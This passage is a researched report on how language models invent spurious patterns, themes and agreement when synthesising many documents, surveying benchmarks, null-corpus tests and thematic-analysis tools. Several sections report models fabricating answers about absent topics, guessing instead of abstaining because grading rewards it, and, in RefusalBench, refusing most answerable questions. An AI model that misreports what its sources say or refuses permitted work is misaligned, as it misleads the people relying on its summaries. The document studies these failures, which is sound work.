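# False patterns in language models' syntheses of many documents

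## What a spurious pattern is and why scattered evidence invites one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can take in hundreds of documents and describe what they have in common. People use them this way on interview transcripts, research papers, public consultations and intelligence files. The result is a synthesis, a statement about the collection as a whole, such as a theme, a trend or a hypothesis about what connects the documents. The material often supports the synthesis, but sometimes the model produces a spurious pattern, which is a claimed theme, trend or connection that the material does not support. A pattern can be spurious even if every fact cited for it is true.

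A spurious pattern is hard to catch mainly because the facts cited for it can all be correct. A careful reader who checks each fact may well end up more confident in the pattern than before.

### Six reports about pumps

Suppose a water company has six short reports about faults at its pumping stations (the company and the reports are invented).

- Report 1: A worn seal stopped the pump. A delivery had arrived that morning.
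- Report 2: Leaves blocked the filter. The alarm stayed silent.
- Report 3: A power cut stopped the pump. A delivery had arrived that morning.
- Report 4: A cable came loose.
- Report 5: The motor overheated. A delivery had arrived that morning. The alarm stayed silent.
- Report 6: A valve froze. No lorry was due; one calls at each station every second day.

A manager asks a model what links the pump faults reported on six mornings, and it answers that deliveries are disrupting the pumps, citing Reports 1, 3 and 5. All three deliveries happened, but the pattern is spurious. A lorry comes every second day, so about three of any six mornings would have a delivery, and each report gives its own unrelated cause for the fault.

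If the model had written that an engineer replaced the pump after the power cut, that would be a fabricated fact, usually called a hallucination. A search of the reports would show that none mentions a replacement. A summary that lists the six causes but leaves out the two silent alarms would be an omission, and the alarms are probably what the company would most want to hear about. One silent alarm is a weak signal, which is a piece of evidence that means little alone and might indicate something only in combination with others. Two out of six is still thin evidence, but it justifies a phone call. If the model answers that pump faults have a variety of causes and call for regular maintenance, it has offered a true but trivial generality that would fit almost any set of pump reports.

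An unsupported claim can still be true. Perhaps heavy lorries do shake the pipes, and a year of records comparing delivery days with other days would show it, but these six reports would still not have supported the claim. That judgement also depends on how often deliveries come anyway, which is seldom included in real documents. If deliveries came only once a month, three out of six would be striking.

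Automatic checks on summaries tend to miss this kind of error. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) counts a factual entity as hallucinated if it appears in the model's summary but in neither the source nor a reference summary, and as omitted if it appears in the reference summary but not in the model's. The delivery claim introduces no new entity, so it passes the hallucination test. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) comes closer, because it separates facts absent from the source from "relation errors", where a wrong verb or preposition distorts the relation between two things. But it compares each summary sentence with one reference document, and no single pump report contradicts the delivery claim. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai,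 Shao and colleagues, 2026) correctly distinguishes hallucination, which concerns whether individual statements are true, from an illusory pattern, which is a relation inferred among statements that may all be accurate. Its formal score for an illusory pattern is the perceived strength of the relation minus the strength the evidence supports.

### Bombs, barns and Klaus Conrad

People were making this mistake long before computers did. The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the word apophenia in a 1958 book on the beginnings of schizophrenia, for an "unmotivated seeing of connections" that comes with a feeling of abnormal meaningfulness. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* describes Conrad's model, in which the patient first feels a tension like an actor's before walking on stage, then relief when the delusional meaning arrives as a revelation. The word now also covers the everyday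 tendency to perceive meaningful connections between unrelated things. Applied to a language model, it can describe only the output and doesn't imply that the model experienced a revelation.

A milder relative is the clustering illusion, the habit of reading something into the clumps and streaks that random processes always produce. The classic case comes from the Second World War. During the flying-bomb attack on London, people frequently asserted that the bombs fell in clusters, and an actuary at the Prudential decided to find out. Clarke (1946), in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution*, took 144 square kilometres of south London, divided them into 576 equal squares, and counted how many squares had taken no hits, one hit, two hits and so on from 537 bombs. If each bomb was equally likely to land in any square, the expected number of squares with k hits is

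576 × e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!, where λ = 537/576 ≈ 0.93.

If the bombs had clustered, there would have been more squares than chance predicts with no hits, and more with many hits. The expected counts were 227 squares with no hits, 31 with three and about nine with four or more. The actual counts were 229, 35 and eight. If bombs fell purely at random, the counts would fit the formula worse than this 88% of the time. Still, someone living in one of those eight squares, with 229 untouched, might understandably suspect that the bombs were aimed. The probabilist Feller concluded that "to the untrained eye randomness appears as regularity or tendency to cluster."

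Shaw and Shaw (2019), in *The flying bomb and the actuary*, repeated the exercise with data from the original bomb-damage maps. They chose a rectangle that held 532 bombs and again got very nearly what chance predicts. Across London as a whole, however, the north took fewer hits than the south. The city-wide pattern was real even though the neighbourhood clusters were accidental, so a finding of "no pattern" applies only to a particular kind of pattern.

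The Texas sharpshooter fallacy adds choice. A man fires at the side of a barn, paints a target around the tightest group of holes, and calls himself a marksman. The holes are real, and his only deception is painting the target after he fires. The logician John Venn told a version in 1866 in which the target is chalked around a single bullet hole in a door.

### Thirty reports and 200 details

How much coincidence should a reader expect from a collection of documents? A small calculation gives a feel for it.

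Take 30 reports, and suppose they could contain any of 200 incidental attributes: a rented van, a man called Peter, a second-hand phone, a Tuesday. Each attribute turns up in each report independently with probability 5%, so nothing links anything. An average attribute appears in one or two reports. The probability that a given attribute appears in five or more is one minus the probability of zero to four appearances:

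P(5 or more) = 1 − Σ C(30, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(30−k), summed over k = 0 to 4, ≈ 0.016

The probability that a given attribute appears in five or more of the 30 reports by chance is about 1.6%. With 200 attributes, about three should appear that often by chance (200 × 0.016), and the probability that at least one does is about 96%. A reader could therefore find a van in five reports and confirm that every mention is accurate, even though the pattern is a coincidence.

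One analyst names the rented van before opening the file and then finds it in five reports. If there is no real pattern, the chance of that was 1.6%, so the analyst is right to be interested. A second analyst reads all the reports first and then notices the vans, but some attribute or other was nearly certain to recur that often by chance. Both analysts could write the same paragraph citing the same five reports, and a reader could not tell from it whether the van was named in advance.

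A reader who picks the question afterwards can also ask about more than the 200 single attributes. Those attributes form 19,900 pairs. By chance, about 50 pairs will occur together in at least two reports ("twice, the man called Peter had a rented van"), and about one pair will occur together in three or more. If the reader splits the reports by region into three groups of ten, about seven attributes will appear by chance in at least three of the ten reports from some region. Widening a category makes a chance pattern easiest to find. If the rented van, the borrowed car and the hired truck all count as "a vehicle belonging to someone else", the chance of such a vehicle in any one report rises from 5% to about 14%, and the chance of finding one in five or more reports rises from 1.6% to 43%. Hardly anyone notices widening a category, because it feels like finding the right word.

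Attributes in real documents clump more than independent ones would, because reports from one town share street names and reports by one officer share pet phrases. The calculated figure of three is therefore probably too low for a real collection, although many of the extra clumps will have an ordinary explanation that somebody could find.

Weak signals are therefore hard to use. Someone who requires each piece of evidence to mean something by itself will reject most coincidences, but also the early traces of a real plot or fault. Someone who combines pieces that mean nothing alone will again admit coincidences like the vans. One good defence is to test the pattern on held-out documents, which come from the same source but which the model did not see when it proposed the pattern. In 30 new reports, an attribute that was shared by chance has a 1.6% chance of reaching a count of five again.

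### Counting the mistakes

With a set of collections in which somebody knows the right answer, every response from the model falls into one of four boxes.

| | Model reports a pattern | Model reports no pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Collection contains a real pattern | Hit | Miss |
| Collection contains no real pattern | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of collections with a real pattern in which the model reports that pattern, so it concerns only the top row. The bottom row requires null corpora, which are document collections built so that the relation being looked for is absent except by chance. The false alarm rate is the share of null corpora in which the model reports a pattern. A model that reports a hidden connection every time will have a high hit rate, so even a long run of hits can't be used to estimate the false alarm rate.

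Someone reading a model's answer usually wants a third number, the false discovery rate, which is the share of all reported patterns that are unsupported. It is calculated from the left-hand column, and it counts patterns rather than collections because a model can report the real connection along with two false ones. The rate depends on the base rate, the share of real collections that contain a pattern of the kind sought. Where real patterns are rare, even a modest false alarm rate can make most reported patterns false.

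In people, at least, the false alarm rate rises when they have reason to expect more signals. Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, had 723 participants judge whether noisy images contained a face or, for half of the participants, a house. When a quarter of the images contained one, participants reported it in 15% of the images that were pure noise. The figure was 22% when half of the images contained one and 26% when three quarters did. The experimenters had told participants when the proportion changed. A prompt asking for "the hidden connection between these files" also suggests to a model that there is one to find, but only experiments on models can show what effect this has.

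### How a model gets through a collection

A language model can synthesize many documents in two basic ways. In the first, the model takes every document into its context window (the text it can process at once) and writes the synthesis in a single pass. In the second, a program splits the documents into batches and has the model summarize each batch, then merge the results, in several rounds if there are many summaries.

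In a single pass, a model can introduce a false link when it picks out details, tallies them, chooses a name broad enough to cover them, or supplies a reason. Tallying deserves more suspicion than it gets, because most themes imply a count ("several reports mention...") and models have been weak at counting across documents. *CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked questions such as how many companies in a set of financial reports took in more cash from financing than from operations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 80% right when the documents totaled at most 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 51% at around a million. That 2025 model has stronger successors, and a wrong count is different from an invented theme, but the result does show how a claim about "several" documents can be wrong.

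Summarizing in batches can create false patterns in other ways. The first three pump reports might be in one batch and the last three in another. In the first summary, two faults follow a delivery, and in the second, one does. The lorry's timetable is in Report 6, so the model doesn't see it when summarizing the first batch and may leave it out of the second summary. When the model merges the summaries, deliveries appear in what look like two independent findings, so it writes that faults repeatedly follow deliveries. Another rewrite changes "follow" to "result from". Merging also favours broader terms. A rented van in one summary and a borrowed car in the next become a vehicle belonging to someone else, which makes a coincidental match more likely.

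How a model merges passages affects how often it rewrites each one. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) argues that merging passages one after another rewrites the earliest ones repeatedly, so that hallucinations and drift in meaning accumulate. Reducing 32 passages to one in sequence can rewrite the first passage 31 times, whereas merging in pairs, level by level, takes five rounds.

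There is little direct evidence that merging adds errors. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations. But when they checked summaries of one novel claim by claim, with the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's now dated Llama 3.1, 59% of claims were correct after merging and 60% after a single pass. Supplying key sentences from the book at each merge raised the figure to 73%. These differences are weak evidence because they come from only one book.

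Merging also loses information. Morrissey (2026) argues in *ReadingMachine* that summarizing summaries drops minority claims, smooths over disagreement and makes claims more general, which leads to what this report calls omissions and trivial truths. ReadingMachine, a program for mapping large collections, therefore extracts small claims first, groups them into themes, and then looks for claims that the themes left out and puts them back. This seems a sensible guard against omission, but it may also force stray claims into themes where they don't belong, and Morrissey has not yet run a formal evaluation. The program also prompts the model to find, within each document, claims that "ONLY become visible when combining information across multiple parts". Both good syntheses and spurious patterns consist of such claims, which can't be checked against any single sentence in the source.

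Which procedure works better seems to depend on the task. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces errors to three sources: connections that cross the boundaries between batches, confusion that grows with the length of the input, and faulty merging. An example of the first is searching for the second-smallest number in a long list. If each batch returns only its own second-smallest number, the answer may be lost, so each batch has to return its two smallest. In tests on GPT-4o and other 2024 models, splitting the text worked better once the input was long enough, unless the task depended heavily on connections across batches. Lu and colleagues' questions depend entirely on such connections, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on them when it read in chunks and kept running notes than when it read everything in a single pass. It scored 68% against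 80% on the smaller collections and 45% against 51% on the larger ones. Finding a theme that runs through a whole collection also depends on these connections, which favours the single pass as long as the documents fit. However, both papers measured correct answers, and neither tested how often a model adds a link to documents that have none.

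## Summaries of several documents on topics they do not discuss

A null corpus for a topic is easy to build from documents that never discuss it. If a model is asked what such documents say about delivery costs, for example, any summary it writes is a false alarm. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024), published in the proceedings of the NAACL language-technology conference in 2025, reports a test of this kind as part of a larger study. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a summary in about 44% of such cases and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo in up to 79%, although the prompt offered the answer "No insights found". The study also found that up to 75% of the content of some summaries was hallucinated, but that figure does not measure how often models summarize a topic the documents never discuss.

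The documents came from SummHay, a benchmark that Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) built for *Summary of a Haystack*. It covers five news topics, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and five conversation topics, such as three students preparing for an exam. For each topic, a language model listed subtopics and wrote several specific points under each one, usually with a number, a date or a name. It then wrote 100 documents of about 750 words, each based on a random selection of these points, with every point appearing in at least five documents. Laban and colleagues therefore knew which documents contained each point without anyone having to read all thousand.

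Belem and colleagues drew sets of two, three, four, five and ten documents from each topic. They tested 500 sets of each size for news and 500 for conversations. The prompt named one subtopic and asked for a bullet list of everything the documents said about it. The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2 72B. Newer models have since replaced all five.

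### What the 75% counts

A model judge, a language model used to grade another model's output, compared the bullets with the annotated points. It first rated whether a bullet covered each annotated point fully, partly or not at all. It then rated whether an annotated point covered each bullet, and the worse of the two verdicts counted. Suppose the annotated point is that one student takes a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study, and the bullet adds that this raised the student's marks. The bullet covers the point fully, but the point covers only part of the bullet, so the verdict should be "partial".

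The main measure is the average share of bullets in a summary that match no annotated point on the subtopic. It ranged from 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations, depending on the model and the number of documents. Belem and colleagues call it a false discovery rate, but it also counts true bullets that belong under another subtopic, are too general, or are missing from the annotators' list. The measure treats partial matches as correct, so it would not count the invented effect on the student's marks as an error.

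The annotations probably explain part of the gap between news and conversations. A pair of conversations contains about five annotated points on average, two of them on the subtopic. A pair of news articles, though slightly shorter, contains about eleven, with five on the subtopic. A model that found both subtopic points in the conversations and added three other true remarks would therefore have an error rate of 60%. When GPT-4o summarized two conversations, 29% of its bullets matched a point on the subtopic, 7% matched an annotated point on something else, and 64% matched no annotated point. GPT-4o seems unlikely to have invented most of those, since 2,000 tokens of dialogue must contain more than five things worth reporting. Belem and colleagues suggest that conversations are harder because they depend more on context, whereas the news articles are full of names and figures. Both explanations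 may be right. The decision about partial matches also moved scores by about 30 percentage points for conversations but by less than five for news.

People who read the bullets found few inventions. Two of the researchers went through more than 700 bullets from sets of two documents and sorted the errors into overlapping categories. Of GPT-4o's 55 errors on news in the ordinary task, 62% were uninformative points, such as restatements of the topic or closing remarks, and 53% broke the instructions, for example by straying off the subtopic or repeating an earlier bullet. Another 22% misrepresented a detail, and none were fabrications. No model's share of fabrications exceeded 9%. (Generic points are a measurement problem that a later section takes up.)

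Spurious patterns are most likely to appear among the misrepresented details, which include one person's opinion presented as a general claim. If up to 45% of news bullets were errors and about a fifth of GPT-4o's errors were misrepresentations, then at most about one bullet in ten misrepresented something, not counting any that passed as partial matches. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) describes a similar confusion. Five models scored worse on hallucination when they had to compress several related documents into 100 words, but the cause was missing detail rather than fabrication.

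Increasing the number of documents from two to ten changed the headline figure by no more than about five percentage points for most models, though it rose by up to ten for Gemini. However, the models missed more of the annotated points as the sets grew. For GPT-4o on conversations, the share of unmatched bullets fell from 71% to 56%, perhaps because ten conversations contain about six points on the subtopic, so each bullet has more to match.

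Errors were more common late in a summary. The first few bullets were often vague opening remarks, but accuracy declined steadily after about the third, and GPT-4o and Gemini often ended with a takeaway or two. Keeping only the first five bullets of GPT-4o's summaries of two news articles reduced the share of unmatched bullets by six percentage points, but it also reduced the share of annotated points found by almost five.

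Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found a similar decline in long summaries of single documents. They divided each summary into fifths and scored how well the source supported the individual facts in each. For Wikipedia articles of 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.76 in the first fifth and 0.61 in the last. Scores for summaries written by people recovered towards the end, and Mistral 7B mostly avoided the decline. In the models that did decline, attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text) shifted from the source to the summary itself as the summary grew. This shift is a plausible cause of the decline, but so far the evidence is only a correlation. Summarizing the source in chunks and merging the results cut the final drop from about ten points to two. These results all come from small models, but errors at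 the end of a summary are a particular problem because the writer often draws everything together there.

### Points that only one document makes

In their second test, Belem and colleagues asked only for points "mentioned in at least two articles", or two conversations. If a model lists a point from only one document, its summary falsely implies that sources agree, which is a small-scale spurious pattern.

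The summaries became shorter, but the share of unmatched bullets rose by an average of ten percentage points for news and four for conversations. Of the news errors the researchers classified by hand, 59% to 67% were points the documents did not share, depending on the model.

Those hand-classified errors are better evidence of false agreement than the ten-point rise, because asking only for shared points also shortens the list of right answers. Two news articles contained an average of 5.2 points on the subtopic, and only 2.6 of them were in both. A model that ignored the new instruction and listed all the points perfectly would go from no errors to 50%. In sets of two conversations, both items in the answer key were always shared, so ignoring the instruction would add no errors, which may be why the rise was smaller there.

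The same arithmetic makes the effect of document count harder to interpret. In sets of ten news articles, an average of 7.0 of the 9.2 points on the subtopic occurred in at least two articles, so a model that listed every point, shared or not, would be wrong only about a quarter of the time. The proportion of shared points that models found fell by up to 33% as the sets grew, most sharply for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because every set contained some real agreement, the test can't measure how often models report agreement when there is none.

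### Topics that no document discusses

In an absent-topic test, Belem and colleagues paired each of 250 document sets with a subtopic that fitted the general theme but that the documents did not explicitly discuss. They instructed the models twice in the prompt to write "No insights found" if nothing was relevant, which gave the models a clear no-pattern option. Llama 3.1 70B did best, abstaining in 71% of the news cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst, abstaining in 21% of the conversation cases. The false alarm rates therefore ranged from 29% to 79%.

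The number of documents mattered much more here than in the headline figure. Abstention fell sharply as the sets grew, especially for conversations. It fell more for the OpenAI models than for Llama, which lost less than eight points.

A false alarm in this test means only that the model wrote something other than the agreed phrase. For example, a user might ask how students manage stress when the only relevant remark in the conversations is one student's advice to take regular breaks in order to remember more. A model that reports this advice has invented nothing, and some readers would find it useful. But if the model writes that students take breaks to manage stress, it has added a motive that nobody in the documents expressed. Ten documents contain more of these loosely related remarks than two, which may explain part of the decline in abstention.

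Even so, these rates would matter to anyone who doesn't know in advance what the files contain. Suppose a manager asks GPT-4o to summarize what the files say about 20 topics, ten of which they never discuss. With a false alarm rate of 44%, it would write summaries for about four of the absent topics. If it also summarized all ten of the others, about 30% of its summaries would be on absent topics.

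### Why a model answers anyway

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the way developers grade their models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so it should guess however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers this way. Developers select and tune models to do well on such tests, so training that reduces guessing can make a model look worse.

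A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns

p − (1 − p) × L,

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put such rules into the prompt and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on short factual questions. The models abstained more as the price of an error rose, but not enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four finished below zero, so a model that never answered anything would have beaten them.

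The 2025 paper also offers a theory of why models get rare facts wrong, based on how seldom those facts occur in the training text. That theory has little bearing on documents supplied in the prompt, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the argument about grading still applies, because grading rewards a guess even when a search for the answer finds nothing.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models had a larger gap between how well they answered questions and how well they abstained from unanswerable ones. Rewarding shorter reasoning helped them abstain. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single training example can change when a reasoning model abstains, which suggests that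 models are often able to abstain but not in the habit of doing so.

But grading incentives leave a lot of the absent-topic result unexplained. Developers of all five models faced much the same benchmarks, yet the false alarm rates ranged from 29% to 79%. The incentives also don't change when someone adds eight more documents. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) tested models after removing all the documents that a question depended on, and most correctly replied "Unanswerable". A model that guessed whenever it could would have guessed then too, so related but irrelevant text seems to be part of what prompts models to answer.

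The form of the request also matters. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions or their source passages so that, for instance, a key fact was missing or two facts conflicted. Models had to answer or return a code for the type of defect. On short questions with a single source, GPT-4o answered only 4% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it could have answered. That is almost the reverse of its behaviour with absent topics. Listing possible defects may imply that something is wrong, just as asking for "all insights" implies that there are some to find. The section on random number series looks at wording that permits the answer "random".

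The grading account therefore seems good at explaining why models are generally reluctant to abstain, but poor at predicting what a particular model will do with a particular set of files. It explains even less about the shared-point errors, where the models had correct answers available but misjudged which documents contained them. It also doesn't explain the true but irrelevant bullets that made up much of the headline figure, because those aren't guesses.

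### Abstention in newer models

Models have become better at abstaining when they answer factual questions from memory. Their progress on questions about documents is uneven, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the absent-topic test on models from 2025 or 2026.

The evidence on memory comes from a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. When it appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a harder version without the questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. Much of that gain comes from greater knowledge, so a better measure of abstention is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model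 fails to get right. The lowest share was 17% when GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, and it is now 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4.

Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Given its net score of 67, about 12% of its answers are wrong, so it still gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains.

The largest study using documents is Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), which used 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, filled a database with invented facts and generated documents from it with templates. Some questions asked about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document lacked. Any specific answer to these questions was a fabrication, so no model had to judge the answers. The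 table gives the percentage of these questions that each model answered with a fabrication, at its best settings.

| Model | 32,000 tokens of documents | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1 | 3 | not tested |
| GLM 4.6 | 7 | 14 | 70 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26 | 30 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6 | 7 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7 | 8 | 10 |
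| Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 57 | not tested |

The median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of these questions even with the shortest documents. DeepSeek improved greatly between two versions, while Zhipu's GLM got worse across three versions at the shortest length. Most models fabricated more as the documents grew longer, and all 11 that Roig tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated answers at least 10% of the time. This agrees with the decline in abstention that Belem and colleagues saw with far shorter inputs.

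Llama 3.1 70B was the best of the five models at abstaining from summaries of absent topics, yet it fabricated answers to half the questions about missing people. It could find facts that were present, answering questions that needed a single document with about 90% accuracy. Its caution in one test did not carry over to the other, so a low fabrication rate on questions about missing people is weak evidence that a model will decline to summarize a missing topic. Missing topics are probably harder for models to handle, because almost any text can seem related to a topic, whereas a name is either in the documents or not.

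The 2025 models that Muhamed and colleagues tested were even worse at abstaining when they worked across several documents. Claude 4 Sonnet refused correctly 73% of the time on short questions with a single source and 36% of the time on questions with several. DeepSeek-R1 did best on the questions with several sources, at 47%. The models declined to answer more often than these figures show, because a refusal counted only if it also gave the right reason. Larger models did no better, and longer reasoning didn't help, but training aimed at refusal did.

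## Themes drawn from interviews and public consultations

In the absent-topic test, the researchers chose the topic and the model only had to report whether the documents discussed it. People who give a model a set of interviews usually want it to choose the topics as well. Almost any set of interviews contains some real themes, so the model's answer is rarely entirely wrong. The best-documented error is presenting a topic that only a few people raised as a concern of the whole group.

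### From a quotation to a theme

Thematic analysis is a standard method for interpreting interviews. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke published its best-known version, which has six phases, in 2006. The analyst reads the transcripts until they are familiar, labels passages with short descriptions called codes, groups similar codes into candidate themes, checks those themes against the material, defines and names them, and writes up the result. Analysts often go back a step, for example when one theme turns out to be two.

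*LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from interviews with software engineers. One engineer said, apparently of a manager, "She had false empathy, it wasn't genuine." GPT-4 coded this as recognizing false empathy, then grouped the code with remarks about other bad managers under the theme "Learning by Contrast with Negative Models". The researchers checked every code and theme, and merged, reworded or discarded some.

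The engineer doesn't mention learning in the quoted sentence. The researchers had already chosen these passages because they related to learning by observation, so the rest of the interview may well justify the theme. But a reader who sees only the quotation and the theme can't tell whether the engineer learned something from the manager or merely disliked her.

Most pipelines imitate the middle phases. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues wrote one prompt for coding, a second for finding themes within each interview and a third for merging the themes of all 15 interviews. They left the first reading and the final write-up to people. In a pipeline like this, the model groups codes using the codes and their attached passages, without the surrounding conversation.

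### Money worries and cardiac arrests

Raza, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-TA*, tried the method on transcripts of nine focus groups with 42 parents whose children had a rare heart defect, in which a coronary artery starts in the wrong place. Three researchers had already analysed the transcripts by hand in about 30 hours and arrived at twelve themes.

The pipeline ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. It cut each transcript, typically about 11,500 words long, into chunks of up to 1,500 words. For each chunk, the model wrote codes with descriptions and supporting quotations. It produced about one code for every 225 words, or roughly 450 in all. The pipeline then split the codes into groups and had the model propose themes for each group and merge them into a final set. This took less than ten minutes, or 90 minutes in a version where the model criticized and revised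 its own themes.

One of the researchers behind the original analysis then read the model's themes. "Managing the financial challenges of care" was about a subject that parents rarely mentioned. "Finding relief in a diagnosis after health crises" gave too much weight to children who had suffered a cardiac arrest. Most parents whose child's defect was found by chance felt more anxious after the diagnosis, not relieved. Both themes have a basis in the transcripts, and every quotation under them could be genuine. But a clinic that took them as typical might set up a financial advice service before addressing parents' anxiety.

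Raza and colleagues don't trace how the money theme arose, but the pipeline could have produced it, since no step counted how many parents raised a concern. The coding prompt asked for an exhaustive list, so one remark about a bill would get a code just as a worry shared by 30 parents would. A parent who talked about bills for ten minutes might fill two chunks and generate several codes, which would look like several sources when the model grouped them.

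The expert also found clear misreadings. The theme "Seeking simplicity in discussing my child's heart condition" came from parents who actually wanted a comprehensive understanding of the condition. A theme about clear communication combined doctors' empathy with the clinical information they gave, and broadening a category in this way makes a pattern easier to find. These findings are the judgement of one person, who had helped to write the human themes, but anyone with the transcripts could count how many parents mentioned money.

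### Agreement with human analysts

Most studies test a model's themes by comparing them with themes that people drew from the same material. Raza and colleagues measured what share of the twelve human themes had a close match among the model's. They call this a hit rate, although it concerns themes within a single collection. The simplest version of the pipeline matched between 75% and 100% of the human themes, depending on the measure of similarity. This score falls only when a human theme has no match, so the money theme could not lower it, and a model that listed 200 themes would probably score very well.

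The threshold for a match was also loose. Raza and colleagues compared the human themes with one another, and their figures imply that the measure that gave the 100% score counted 55% of pairs of different human themes as matches. The model judge that gave the 75% score was much stricter, matching only about 2% of such pairs.

A model's list of topics can also match a human-made one when the model hasn't been shown the documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to list topics for a collection of US congressional bills without showing it any of them. More than 95% of its topics were in the human-made list, which is unsurprising because Congress regularly legislates on health, tax and farming. For a set of specially written science fiction stories, at most two of its topics resembled the right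 ones. Agreement between a model and people is therefore weakest as evidence when the subject is familiar, as the worries of parents with sick children surely are.

That was a side experiment in a study of 120 people, who answered questions about the bills or the stories before and after using a tool for finding topics. One tool was LDA, an older statistical method that lists words that tend to occur together. TopicGPT and LLooM had a language model write the topics. In BASS, the researchers' own tool, users approved or rewrote a model's suggestions. Answers improved with every tool. Automatic scores showed no clear advantage for language models over LDA, but human raters preferred the answers of people who had used BASS.

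In the same study, TopicGPT invented a theme when given a collection of mathematics competition problems. It reported the topic "Agriculture" and described it as being about farming policies. The problems were in effect a null corpus for farm policy, so the topic was a false alarm. Li and colleagues attribute this to the tool's sensitivity to its prompt template. TopicGPT gives the model fixed examples of topics, and agriculture is a standard topic for bills, so the topic may have come from one of the examples. On the science fiction stories, TopicGPT found one broad topic, science and technology, with three subtopics, which is closer to a true but trivial generality.

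Asking experts which analysis they prefer avoids the need for a single right answer. Martinez Montes and colleagues showed four evaluators the human and model codes for 24 interview passages without saying which were which. The evaluators chose the model's codes in 58 of 95 judgements (61%), though one chose them 20 times out of 23 and another only 10 times out of 24. The researchers suspect that the wording partly influenced these choices, because the model's codes were concise and well phrased even when they strayed from what participants meant. The evaluators later found that some of the model's final themes had unclear boundaries. Some models in this study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, were newer than those Raza tested, but all date from 2025 or earlier.

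A model can find the same broad themes as human analysts but miss the detail. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), Parkington, Teferra and colleagues compared GPT-4o's analysis of 99 interviews with healthcare workers to a human analysis. The broad categories were similar, but people produced more detailed codes and themes. GPT-4o stopped adding new codes after 15 to 20 interviews, while the human analysis took at least 90 to reach that point. The model may have been fitting later interviews into categories it already had, which would hide rare concerns.

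Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 56 studies of this kind and found no agreed way to evaluate them. A surgeon they interviewed compared the task to "shooting in the dark". They propose, among other things, reporting a novelty rate, the share of a model's themes that match none of the human analysts' themes. This would at least count the extra themes that Raza's score leaves out, but it isn't a false discovery rate, because the analysts may have missed a real theme, and a theme that matches one of theirs can still exaggerate how many people shared it. Agreement with the analysts is good evidence that a model found what they noticed, but much weaker evidence that it added nothing false.

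### The UK government's Consult tool

Counts matter more in public consultations than in interviews, because officials want to know which concerns are most common. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. The underlying software, ThemeFinder, generates a list of themes for each question from all the responses, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more of those themes.

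*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Consult on a live Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations responded. Four officials suggested merges, splits and additions to the list of themes over several rounds before Consult used it. Six reviewers then divided the responses among themselves and corrected the themes that Consult had assigned to each.

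The measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer kept, and recall is the share of the reviewer's final themes that Consult had already assigned:

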